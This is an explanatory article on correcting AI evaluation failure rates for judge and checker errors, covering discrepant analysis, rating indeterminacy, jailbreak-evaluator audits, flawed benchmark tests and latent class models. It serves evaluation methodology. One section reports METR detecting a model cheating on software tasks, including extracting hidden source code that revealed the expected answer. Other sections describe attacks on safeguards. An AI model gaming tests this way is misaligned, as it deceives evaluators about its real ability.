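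Ravikumar's annotator used a form that displayed the judge's verdict. To test whether this affected the labels, Ravikumar had 59 items labelled again with the verdict hidden, and 56 labels (94.9%) stayed the same. That is mildly reassuring, but the second form also showed partly different catalogue entries, and all three changed labels involved entries that differed between the forms. The test also had only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point effect. Hiding the verdict from the start takes almost no effort and prevents it from influencing the annotator.

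### Re-examining only the disagreements

Asking a more senior expert to review only the cases where the judge model and a checker disagree saves a lot of reading, but it makes the judge and the checker look more accurate than they are.

In the company's 500 checked runs, the judge and the checkers both called 13 runs failures, both passed 467, and disagreed on the other 20. Suppose a senior panel that is always right rereads those 20. It finds real failures in 5 of the 17 runs that only the judge called failures and in 2 of the 3 that only the checkers did. Suppose also that 5 of the 467 runs that both passed were real failures, but nobody rereads those 467.

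| | Failures in the sample | Caught by the judge | Caught by the checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers' verdicts | 16 | 13 (81%) | 16 (100%) |
| After rereading the 20 disagreements | 20 | 18 (90%) | 15 (75%) |
| True status | 25 | 18 (72%) | 15 (60%) |

The panel made no mistakes, but its review raised the judge's estimated sensitivity from 81% to 90%, further from the true value of 72%. The panel could credit the judge for catching failures that the checkers had missed, but it never saw the failures that both the judge and the checkers had missed.

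Medical researchers call this procedure discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution, and they argued about it in the 1990s. New DNA tests for chlamydia seemed to detect infections that the standard method, growing the bacteria in the lab, had missed. Green, Black and Johnson (1998) explained that many specimens that are positive on a more sensitive new test will have been negative on the old one, and that retesting them lets researchers reclassify the people who really were infected. Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that the resulting estimates of sensitivity and specificity are too high, even if the test that settles the disagreements is perfect.

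Hawkins and colleagues take a position between the two. Either set of estimates can be closer to the truth, because resolving disagreements always raises the estimates, but the unresolved ones are often too low. If the judge and the checkers had never missed the same failure, the resolved figure of 90% would have been exactly right. But the disagreements contain no information about how many mistakes the two share.

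*Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written for test makers by the FDA, the US medical regulator, rejects the practice. The agency knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements. Resolving them with a reliable third test can show which of two methods is right more often, but not by how much. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* follows this advice. A third test agreed with the new panel in 55 of 86 disagreements and with the established one in 31, and the researchers reported these counts without changing any result.

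#### Rereading some of the agreements

The remedy is to re-examine a random share of the agreements as well. Hawkins and colleagues credit the idea to Meier (1998) and give an estimator for it. They sort specimens into four groups by the results of the two tests and apply a perfect third test to a random sample from each group. They then multiply the share of diseased specimens in each sample by the size of its group. The company would use the same weighting if it checked flagged and unflagged runs at different rates.

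The invented example has 3,000 specimens, with 200 retested from each group. The new test's sensitivity is 90% when compared with the imperfect reference and 95.6% after the correction, give or take 1.4 points. By the same figures, resolving only the disagreements would have given 98.6%. The design uses the expensive third test 800 times, while comparing the new test directly with the third test would take about 1,450 uses for the same precision.

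The company's panel could reread the 20 disagreements, the 13 agreed failures and a random 100 of the 467 agreed successes. Each failure found among those 100 would count as 4.67 failures among the 467. But if there were only 5 shared misses in all 467, the panel would have a 30% chance of finding none, and even if it found none, there could be about a dozen. When failures are rare, a small sample of agreements can reveal a large number of shared misses but can't rule out a few, and here a few would change the estimated sensitivity considerably.

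Many datasets settle their labels by a similar-looking procedure. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) uses VerifyBench, which tests whether judge models can tell if an answer matches a reference answer. At least two annotators labelled each item, and a third adjudicated. Two annotators who make the same mistake can still put a wrong label in the dataset, but the procedure does not favour the judge under test, because that judge plays no part in deciding which items get another look. The FDA likewise allows a reference to use further tests depending on the results of earlier ones, but not depending on the result of the test under evaluation.

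### Errors and disputed definitions

Better checking reduces error, but some disagreements about whether a run failed are not errors. An evaluation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is an example. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than it had from any other public model in the same test setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

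| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR's detection of cheating can miss cases or raise false alarms, and experts could measure those errors on a set of checked runs. But no calibration set can settle whether a run with cheating should count as a failure, because that depends on how failure is defined. Even if experts agreed about what the model did in every run, they would still be left with all three time horizons.

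How to count cheating runs depends on what the figure is for. A customer who wants a task done as instructed should count cheating as failure. That rule may understate what the model is capable of, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with tasks it did not solve. Excluding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a high time horizon. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

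The FDA warns against discarding test results that are neither positive nor negative. One option it suggests is to report the results twice, first counting all the unclear cases as positive and then counting them all as negative. An evaluator can do the same with a disputed category of runs, correcting each of the two failure rates separately for labelling error.

### Runs with two reasonable labels

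Sometimes even a careful reader with a written definition finds both labels reasonable. Suppose the agent books the right restaurant for half an hour later than the user asked, because nothing earlier was free, and the definition doesn't cover such a case. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call a rating task indeterminate when it contains cases like this. They separate three reasons why human ratings vary: people interpret the case differently, they make slips, and they have to pick one answer when they think more than one is reasonable.

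The last reason is easy to overlook because different opinions can produce the same votes. Suppose 30% of raters accept only "failure" as a label for the late booking, 30% accept only "success" and 40% accept either. If all must choose one label, and a quarter of the last group choose "failure", 40% of all raters will call the run a failure, although 70% consider that label reasonable. The votes would be the same if 40% of raters accepted only "failure" and 60% only "success". Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters make no slips, their views can be recovered from such votes only if the form has an option for every combination of acceptable answers, such as "either". They call the alternative a response set, in which raters tick every label they find reasonable.

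In the simulations, a single rating per item led to a different decision than the whole population of raters would have made in 30% of cases. Adding the missing option made one rating about as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it. Raters' mistakes had only a modest effect on which judge came out best, but they had a significant effect on the estimated rate of the property being rated, which is the effect that matters when estimating a failure rate.

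They also tested five judge models on Civil Comments, a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The ratings did not separate "not toxic" from "hard to say", so nobody can know how many people in that combined group would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed with the raters about whether to remove a comment 61% of the time, and Mistral Small agreed 6% of the time. If 40% would have, Claude agreed 42% of the time and Mistral 100%. These models are old, but newer ones could not recover the information missing from the ratings either.

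The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen by their agreement with single-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets.

The company therefore has to say whose opinion counts and how. Guerdan and colleagues point out that PPI treats one human rating per item as the true answer. If each of the 500 runs has one randomly assigned checker, PPI estimates the probability that a randomly chosen checker would call a randomly chosen run a failure. This is a sensible quantity, but it can differ from the share of runs that most checkers would call failures.

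### Correcting towards a stated procedure

If experts make mistakes and some runs have no single right label, a sceptic could say that there is nothing to correct towards, and that the correction just means replacing a judge model's opinion with an expert's and calling the result the truth.

The objection goes too far, because facts can settle many disagreements. A judge model is wrong if it passes a run because the agent reported placing an order that doesn't exist. The objection is stronger for labels like "toxic" or "unhelpful", where two careful people can know all the facts and still disagree.

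For medical tests, the FDA defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present, and accepts that doctors, laboratories and regulators choose that method by opinion and practice. If there is no reference standard, a panel of experts may be able to construct one by writing down criteria, independently of the new test's results and ideally before anyone collects a specimen. If that is impossible, researchers should report how often the new test agrees with the comparison method, and should not call the figures sensitivity and specificity.

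An evaluator can do the same. The company could define a failure as a run that at least two of three trained reviewers call a failure, using a particular rubric and the supplier's records. The true failure rate θ is then the probability that a run would count as a failure under this procedure. This rate is well defined even if there is no further fact about whether a run failed, and the company can estimate it by applying the procedure to a sample of runs.

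The company can then claim only that reviewers using this rubric would fail 2.6% of runs, which is useless if the rubric is poor. It should also have a second group of reviewers repeat the procedure on a random sample to see whether the results are stable. If the two groups' failure rates differ by two points, an interval of ±1.2 points around either one is misleading.

A majority vote of three reviewers would nearly eliminate the effect of the 2% false-alarm rate if their errors are independent. The chance that at least two of them wrongly mark a successful run as a failure is about 0.1%, and a perfect judge model would then appear to catch 96% of failures instead of 57%. The vote would not help if all three misread the rubric in the same way.

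A second checker can provide most of the benefit without reading every run. Among 500 random runs, a single checker with a 2% false-alarm rate would report about 23 failures, of which 13 are real. The second checker can read those 23 transcripts, mixed with some that the first one passed, without seeing any earlier verdict. Counting a run as a failure only when both checkers call it one removes nearly all the false alarms and requires only a few dozen extra readings.

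## Error rates that change with the model, the task or the number of attempts

On the company's archive, the judge model had a measured sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 3%. Even if the experts who checked the archive made no mistakes, these figures apply to every new agent and every kind of errand only if the judge model's error rates are the same for all of them.

Labelling error is differential when s or f depends on something besides a run's true status, such as which model produced the run or what the task was. *Know Thy Judge*, a study of judges that look for harmful content, found that changes to the outputs, such as their style, could raise the share of harmful outputs a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. A developer that trains its next model to write differently could change a judge's error rates without changing how often the model fails.

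### One correction for two models

Suppose experts have checked runs by model B, and an evaluator uses the error rates from those runs to correct the label rates of both B and a newer model, A. The judge's true error rates are s_B and f_B on B's runs, and s_A and f_A on A's. Model A's label rate is f_A + (s_A − f_A)θ_A. Correcting it with B's error rates gives

(p_A − f_B)/J_B = θ_A + [(1 − θ_A)(f_A − f_B) + θ_A(s_A − s_B)]/J_B.

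The second term is the bias. In the brackets, the difference in false-positive rates is weighted by A's proportion of non-failures, and the difference in sensitivity by A's proportion of failures. Dividing by J_B magnifies the total. B's corrected rate has no such bias, so all of A's bias carries over into the comparison. Fiedler derives the same formula with correct answers coded as positive.

Take last month's agent, which failed 5.2% of the time, and this month's, which fails 2.6% of the time. Suppose the new agent writes longer reports and the judge model finds more in them to object to, so that it now flags 82% of failures and 5% of non-failures. The new label rate is

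0.82 × 0.026 + 0.05 × 0.974 ≈ 7.0%,

which is the same as last month's. The company would conclude that the agent had not improved, although it had halved its failures. By the formula, the bias is 0.02/0.77, or 2.6 percentage points, which is exactly the size of the improvement.

Nearly all of this bias comes from the false-positive rate. If sensitivity alone had risen by two points, the bias would have been less than 0.1 points.

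The correction magnifies a mismatch only slightly when J is 0.77, but when J is 0.10, the same two-point rise in both error rates would bias the result by 20 points. The labels shrink the real difference between two models. Dividing by J restores that difference, but it also enlarges any difference that the judge created. If the raw labels put the wrong model ahead, a shared correction keeps it ahead and widens its lead.

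### What happened in simulations

Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracies differed by five percentage points. The judge recognised failures and non-failures equally well. One set of simulations varied J while keeping it 0.05 higher for one model than for the other. Another fixed J at 0.3 for one model and increased the difference in J between the two.

The shared Rogan–Gladen correction gave intervals that contained the true difference less often than the stated 95%, even at moderate values of J. When the gap in J reached 0.3, the corrected comparison had more bias and worse coverage than the raw labels. This follows from the correction formula. Suppose a model fails 30% of the time, and the evaluator corrects its label rate with error rates from another model whose J is 0.30. If the first model's J is 0.35, the bias is about 3 points. If it is 0.60, the bias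 is 20 points, which is four times the true difference in the simulations.

Using separate error rates for each model removed much of the bias, but the estimates varied a lot. Tuned PPI, which needs checked answers from each model, kept coverage close to 95% throughout. The simulations suited this method because the checked and unchecked answers matched perfectly.

### A comparison that reversed

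Fiedler then tried the methods on MMLU-Pro, whose answer key shows whether each answer is correct. The tested models were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A judge model saw each question and the tested model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether the reasoning was accurate and led to the right answer. A random third of the questions served as the calibration set. The shared correction used only Qwen's checked answers, to simulate having an established model, Qwen, and a new one, Gemma, with no budget for checking the new model's answers.

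When Mistral Large judged answers to the biology questions, J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The judge caught similar shares of wrong answers, 35% of Gemma's and 40% of Qwen's, but it rejected 25% of Gemma's right answers and only 1% of Qwen's. Some of those rejections may reflect the definition of failure, since a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

The table below gives the results as failure rates. The estimates are medians over bootstrap samples, so the last column is not always an exact subtraction.

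| Method | Gemma | Qwen | Gemma minus Qwen, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 23.4% | 28.2% | −4.8 |
| Raw labels | 30.1% | 17.4% | +12.7 (7.9 to 17.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | 75.6% | 42.3% | +33.0 (19.4 to 49.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 42.5% | 42.3% | +0.2 (−52.8 to 63.5) |
| Tuned PPI | 19.3% | 34.2% | −14.9 (−23.7 to −5.9) |

Gemma was the better model, but it came out behind on the raw labels and much further behind after the shared correction. Because the correction used Qwen's 1% false-positive rate, it counted nearly all of Gemma's wrongly rejected answers as real failures, then divided by 0.38. A reader could not have told from the interval of 19 to 49 points that the sign was wrong.

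Using separate error rates avoided the confident mistake but gave an interval more than 100 points wide. Tuned PPI got the order right but exaggerated the difference, and its interval also excluded the true value. Qwen's corrected rate was 14 points too high even though it used Qwen's own error rates. All of these figures come from one random split of the questions, so some of the error is probably bad luck.

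### Testing whether error rates match

Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model before trusting a corrected figure, and reporting the difference in J between the two models with a confidence interval. If J is low, any corrected estimate will be unstable. If the difference is clearly not zero, the models should not share a correction. In biology, this check would have shown that the models needed separate corrections, because the interval for the difference ran from 0.13 to 0.46.

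The diagnostic is less useful when the interval includes zero. On the mathematics questions, the true failure rates of Gemma and Qwen were within 0.3 points of each other. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference just included zero. Yet the shared correction put Gemma's failure rate 8.9 points above Qwen's (interval 3.0 to 15.6). With a better judge, Gemma 4 31B, J was nearly equal for the two models, at 0.64 and 0.67, but the shared correction was still wrong by about six points. Fiedler therefore describes an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient, and the diagnostics as warning signals rather than a test that an evaluation can pass.

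An interval for the difference between two error rates can include zero simply because it is wide. Suppose a company checks 400 non-failures from each of two agents, and the judge model's false-positive rate is 3% for one agent and 5% for the other. That difference is enough to hide the fact that one agent fails half as often as the other, but the interval would include zero about 70% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the company would need to check about 1,500 non-failures from each agent.

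Another reason is that error rates can differ even when J is the same. The judge model was stricter with the company's new agent, which raised s and f by two points each and left J unchanged. The difference in J would have been zero even if measured perfectly, but the comparison would still have been wrong by 2.6 points.

It is better to compare the two error rates separately. In the mathematics data, Mistral Large rejected 11% of Gemma's right answers and 5% of Qwen's, and the interval for that difference, 2.1 to 9.9 points, excluded zero. The difference was not apparent in J because J also includes the sensitivity, which was measured on fewer answers and was much less certain. Fiedler calculates that the mismatch in error rates explains 5.4 points of the 7.3-point error in Gemma's corrected failure rate.

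An evaluator can also put the differences in s and f, with their uncertainty, into the bias formula. This shows how large a bias the checks leave possible, which is more useful than knowing whether an interval includes zero. For the company, even if the measured false-positive rates were identical, 400 checked non-failures from each agent would not rule out a bias of about three points in either direction, which is more than the new agent's whole failure rate.

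All of this requires checking runs from every model, which the shared correction was meant to avoid. If the checked runs are a random sample of each model's runs, the company can use them in tuned PPI without assuming anything about the judge's error rates. Testing for stability is useful mainly when the company hopes to skip the checks for later agents, and then it has to assume that those agents will resemble the ones it tested.

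That assumption is easier to defend if the calibration set covers several models. In *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, 14 models judged one another's feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A regression that modelled each judge's two error rates, calibrated on human labels for five of the models, estimated the rates with a maximum error of 1.2%, compared with 2.8% for the best method of combining the judges' votes. The labels took about 200 hours of human work and the result covers only one kind of task, but it shows that very lenient judges can still be consistent enough for their errors to be corrected.

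### Testing judges on outputs that another judge flagged

Error rates are particularly likely to vary in tests of a model's safeguards, where attackers try to get the model to produce harmful content it should refuse to produce. A harmful output counts as a failure, and the failure rate is usually called the attack success rate. Different attacks produce outputs that look quite different, and a judge that works well on one kind may work badly on another.

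*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured this by comparing the verdicts of four widely used safety judges with human labels on outputs from four models under five methods of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, many of the judges did little better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. When the harmful requests were sent unmodified, one of the judges, the HarmBench classifier, was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. In a balanced set, J is twice the accuracy minus one, so these figures correspond to a J of −0.10 and 0.16.

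Choosing a different cut-off for the judges' scores did not help. Another judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful output from Llama higher than a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Random scoring would do so 50% of the time.

These numbers require caution because the audit first scored every output with a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful. Most attacks fail, so labelling every output would have used up the budget on reading thousands of refusals.

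*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports its human labels inconsistently. It gives the total as 6,442 in one place, but the two batches of labels, 2,370 and 4,272, add up to 6,642, which is also the total in the abstract on the conference's website. It also gives 78% as the share for the 1,437 harmful outputs and 22% for the 5,205 harmless ones. The counts seem to be right and the percentages swapped, because people scored outputs from 1 to 5, with 3 and above counting as harmful, and the number of outputs fell with each higher score. The two lowest scores must therefore hold at least 40% of the outputs, so the harmless group cannot be only 22%. About 22% of the outputs that people labelled were harmful, and the rest were StrongREJECT's false alarms.

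#### Why selected outputs make judges look worse

Selecting outputs this way makes the other judges look less accurate than they would on all the models' outputs. One judge had already mislabeled every harmless output in the sample, and judges tend to mislabel the same outputs.

Suppose the company tests a second judge model that has the same overall error rates as its first one. The second judge flags 58 of the 1,948 non-failures and 42 of the 52 failures. Half of its false alarms, 29, are on transcripts that the first judge also wrongly flagged. It catches 38 of the 42 failures that the first judge caught.

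| Runs used to test the second judge | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 runs | 42/52 = 81% | 58/1,948 = 3% | 0.78 |
| The 100 runs the first judge flagged | 38/42 = 90% | 29/58 = 50% | 0.40 |

Someone who saw only the second row would think the judge was almost useless at recognising successful runs. The selection also leaves out every failure that the first judge missed.

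Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, found a much higher accuracy for the HarmBench classifier, which agreed with human labels on 88.3% of 400 responses in a dataset that included refusals and was not limited to outputs flagged by a judge. The models and attacks also differed, so selection probably explains only part of the gap. Still, "judges are no better than a coin flip" describes the hard cases that StrongREJECT flagged. That finding is relevant to a team deciding whether a second judge could replace human review of flagged outputs, but it does not provide the error rates needed to correct a full evaluation.

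Mu also shows why success rates from different papers are hard to compare. On a second dataset of 330 responses, none of them refusals, the best of six evaluation methods wrongly flagged 3.9% of the failed attacks as successful. The scores for JailbreakBench, another common method, imply a rate of about 12%. An attack that never worked would therefore seem to succeed about three times as often in a paper that used JailbreakBench as in one that used the best method.

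#### Scaling by precision

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that people confirmed as harmful. In one example, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest corrected rate.

For a rate per output, this multiplication gives sθ, the rate of confirmed failures, which has verification bias because only flagged runs are checked. The precision must also come from the same attack and model.

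Safety tests often report a rate per request rather than per output, and count an attack as successful if any attempt was flagged. Multiplying that rate by precision is then correct only if each flagged request has exactly one flagged output. Suppose precision is 22% and a request has ten flagged outputs. If each is real or false independently of the others, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or about 92%, so multiplying by 22% would exclude most of the real successes. The true figure is likely to be lower than 92%, because a request that yields one false alarm probably yields more. The paper recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request before concluding that an attack worked.

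### Counting a task as failed if any attempt is flagged

Repeated attempts also create false alarms. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent N attempts at a task and counts the task as failed if the judge model flags any of them. If the agent never fails and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of a false flag on the task is

1 − (1 − f)^N.

With a false-positive rate of 1% and 100 attempts, this is 63%.

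| Attempts per task | f = 0.1% | f = 1% | f = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 26% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

One of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. To keep the chance of at least one false positive below 5% over that many attempts, a judge would have to flag fewer than one in about 195,000 harmless outputs. Every judge in that study has a much higher false positive rate.

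The formula gives too high a figure if the judge's mistakes cluster on a few tasks. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one attempt in five on 5% of the tasks and none on the rest. The average false-positive rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts at each task, only about 5% of tasks have a false flag instead of 63%. Labels for repeated attempts at the same task are often correlated in this way, so the evaluator needs to measure the false-flag rate per task directly.

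More attempts also make it easier to catch a task on which the agent really fails, but they raise the chance of a false flag much more. With 100 attempts, an f of 1% and an s of 80%, a task with a single real failure has a 93% chance of being flagged and a task with none has a 63% chance. Measured per task, J is 0.29, compared with 0.79 for a single attempt. An evaluator therefore cannot use single-attempt error rates to correct an any-of-100 failure rate. If one agent had 10 attempts per task and another had 100, the second would look much less reliable even if neither ever failed.

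The simplest remedy is for a person to read the flagged attempts on each task until they find a real failure. One is enough to show that the task has a failure, so this takes little reading when real failures are common. It removes the false flags, and misses matter less when the model fails a task repeatedly. For a task with three real failures, a judge with a sensitivity of 80% would miss all three less than 1% of the time if its errors were independent.

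### Thresholds and missed cases

Misses matter more when the pass mark is high. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by the research organisation FAR.AI of how well leading models withstand attempts to obtain dangerous information. An attack counts as universal for a model and a subject area if it succeeds on at least 75% of the area's 72 requests. Automated evaluators decide whether each attempt succeeded.

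FAR.AI staff labelled 600 responses to validate the evaluators. The automated verdict was wrong on 8 of 354 harmless responses (a 2.3% false-positive rate) and missed 58 of 246 harmful ones (23.6%). The miss rate varied by subject, from 11% in cybersecurity to 33% in biology.

If these error rates held for every attack, a label rate of 75% would require a true success rate of

(0.75 − 0.023)/(0.764 − 0.023) ≈ 98%.

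In biology, an attack that worked every time would be labeled a success only 67% of the time on average. If labeling errors were independent, it would have about an 8% chance of reaching the required 54 labeled successes out of 72. A low count of universal attacks in biology would therefore be weak evidence of strong safeguards.

Timm and colleagues acknowledge the misses and say that there may be more successful attacks than they counted, but they do not correct the counts. Their miss rate also can't safely be used to correct them, because it depends on how many responses the evaluator flags. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, the two models that attacks often succeeded against, they chose 400 responses so that about half had been flagged. This sample shows how often each verdict is wrong, since 188 of the 194 flagged responses were harmful, as were 58 of the 206 unflagged ones. If those proportions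 held, an evaluator that flagged 10% of all responses would miss 72% of the harmful ones, while one that flagged 75% would miss 9%.

For an attack with a label rate of 75%, these shares give a true success rate of about 80%, not 98%. Neither figure is reliable, because each rests on an untested assumption that an attack at the threshold resembles the average attack in some way. Both suggest that an attack must truly succeed more than 75% of the time to reach the 75% threshold.

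Timm and colleagues argue that the evaluators' errors do not affect comparisons between models. The miss rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, 25% and 23%, support this for those two. The miss rate is unknown for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, because people found no harmful responses among the 100 they read for each model. That result still puts the true success rate of the attempts sampled below about 4%, without any assumption about the evaluators. But the leaderboard ranks newer models from three of the four developers, and the validation did not directly measure the evaluators' errors on those.

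The staff also reread the 84 responses on which the evaluators and the first human label disagreed, which lowered the measured miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. Because they reread only these responses, they could not find harmful ones that both the evaluators and the first label had missed.

### Errors fixed by the task

A test script's errors depend on the task, so its false-positive rate can be near 100% on one task and zero on the next. Repeating each task gives a more precise estimate of how often the script rejects the agent's work, but does not bring that estimate closer to the agent's true failure rate.

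In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 tasks, out of 500 in SWE-bench Verified, that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, had flawed tests that reject correct repairs. If those tests rejected every correct repair, an agent that never made a mistake would still fail 16% of the benchmark, however many times it attempted each task. The true figure is probably lower, since a flawed test may accept some correct repairs and reject others.

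When the same tests reject every agent's correct repairs, they shrink the differences between agents' labeled failure rates without changing the ranking. Two agents that fail 5% and 2.5% of the time on the sound tasks would have labeled failure rates of about 20.6% and 18.5%. The ranking is less reliable if one agent has already been trained on benchmark problems. OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorized the official repair could pass a test that rejects other correct repairs, giving the test a lower false-positive rate for that model than for others.

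Errors of this kind also make estimates from a calibration set less precise. Suppose an evaluator checks 50 runs of each of 100 tasks, and the scripts for 10 of those tasks reject all correct work. The 5,000 runs provide only 100 independent observations of whether a script is sound. The standard error of the 10% false-positive rate is therefore about 3 percentage points, not the 0.4 points that the binomial formula gives for 5,000 runs. Checking one run from each of 1,000 tasks would estimate the rate more precisely than checking thousands of runs from the same 100 tasks.

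Unlike a judge model's errors, though, a faulty test can be fixed permanently. Fixing it corrects the labels of every agent's runs on that task, with no need for statistical adjustment. The hard part is knowing which tests to inspect. OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, which is a sensible way to find tests that reject correct work. Because of this selection, the 59.4% does not apply to the other 362 tasks. The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong repairs, because models tend to pass tasks with lenient tests.

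## Repeated labels without checked answers

Expert checks are slow and expensive, and an evaluator may not have any. The company could instead have the judge model label every run several times and use the disagreements among the labels to estimate how often the judge errs. Statisticians do this with a latent class model, which treats each run's true status as unobserved (latent) and estimates the error rates from the pattern of labels.

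### Three labels on every run

Suppose the judge model labels each of the 2,000 runs three times, and its mistakes are like coin tosses. Every real failure has an 80% chance of a failure label on each reading, every non-failure has a 3% chance, and one reading has no influence on the next. The number of failure labels on a run then follows a binomial distribution, with probability s for failures and f for non-failures. Nobody knows which runs failed, so the observed counts follow a mixture of the two. The probability of k failure labels out of N is

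P(K = k) = C(N, k) · [θ s^k (1 − s)^(N − k) + (1 − θ) f^k (1 − f)^(N − k)].

The table compares this mixture, for a true failure rate of 2.6%, with what the company would see if every run had the same 5% chance of being labeled a failure.

| Failure labels out of three | Runs, from the mixture | Runs, if all were alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,778 | 1,715 |
| 1 | 170 | 271 |
| 2 | 25 | 14 |
| 3 | 27 | 0 |

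The label rate is 5% in both columns, but only the mixture produces a group of runs that the judge model flags all three times.

With one label per run, the company learns a single number, the label rate, and has three unknowns. Two labels give it two free proportions, because the shares of runs with zero, one and two failure labels must add up to 1. Three labels give it three, which is enough. Let m₁ be the share of all labels that are failure labels, m₂ the share of pairs of labels on the same run that are both failure labels, and m₃ the share of runs with three. Then s and f are the two solutions of

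x² − ax + b = 0, where a = (m₃ − m₁m₂)/(m₂ − m₁²) and b = am₁ − m₂.

The counts in the table give m₁ = 0.0502, m₂ = 0.0177 and m₃ = 0.0135. The solutions are 0.80 and 0.03, and the Rogan–Gladen formula then gives a failure rate of 2.6%.

The equation doesn't show which solution is s, so the mirror image, in which the agent fails 97.4% of the time, fits equally well. Assuming that Youden's J is positive rules out the mirror image. Zhang and Martinez prove that, under this assumption, three or more labels per run determine all three unknowns.

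If the coin-toss assumption holds, the 95% margin for the failure rate is about ± 0.9 points without any expert checks. The company got the same margin from 500 expert checks when the experts read every flagged transcript.

### Patient records and skin tests

The best-known model of this kind comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often observers make mistakes in patient records when the true answer is unavailable. Its model gives each observer separate error rates. With three judges, the model has seven unknowns (θ, and s and f for each judge), and the eight possible patterns of labels provide seven free proportions.

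The EM algorithm alternates between two steps. The first uses the current guesses of θ, s and f to calculate each run's probability of being a failure. In the company's example, this is 99.8% for a run with three failure labels, 80% with two and 3% with one. The second step counts each run as that fraction of a failure and recalculates θ, s and f. Here the fractions add up to about 52 failures in 2,000 runs, or 2.6%, so the estimates have stopped changing. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic warn in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2023) that the algorithm often returns probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely plausible. Their software uses a Bayesian version by default.

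Two labels per run can also be enough if the runs come from two populations with different failure rates. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed this for two medical tests. The two tests have four possible patterns of results, so each population gives three free proportions, six in all. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are also six unknowns, which are two error rates for each test and one disease rate for each population.

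Hui and Walter's example used two skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. The estimated disease rates were 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium, and the two tests missed an estimated 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Laboratory cultures had confirmed tuberculosis in 362 patients from the sanatorium study, and the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% of them. The estimates agree well with these figures, but the comparison covers only missed cases, and Hui and Walter needed patients with confirmed diagnoses to make it.

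An evaluator could apply the method to two judges and two agents, but it requires each judge to have the same error rates on both agents' runs. The judge that rejected 25% of Gemma's right answers and 1% of Qwen's would badly violate this requirement.

### A transcript that fools the judge every time

All these methods assume conditional independence, which means that among runs with the same true status, an error in one label does not make an error in another more likely. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is much less reasonable for a judge model that reads the same transcript again.

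Suppose the agent reports placing an order that doesn't exist, and nothing in the transcript contradicts the report. The judge model passes the run on the first reading and will probably do so on the next nine for the same reason. Under a latent class model, the ten labels would count as overwhelming evidence of success.

If all of the judge model's errors were like this, it would flag the same 80% of failures and 3% of non-failures every time, and never flag the other runs. About 5% of runs would have only failure labels and 95% would have none. The latent class model would fit these data perfectly with s = 1, f = 0 and a failure rate of 5%. This estimate would equal the company's uncorrected label rate, and the judge would appear to make no errors.

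If only some errors repeat, the estimated failure rate is less biased. Suppose half of the errors repeat every time and the other half are random. With three labels per run, the model would estimate a sensitivity of 94%, a false-positive rate of 1.5% and a failure rate of 3.8%, about halfway between the true rate and the label rate. The model would again fit perfectly, because it has as many unknowns as free proportions.

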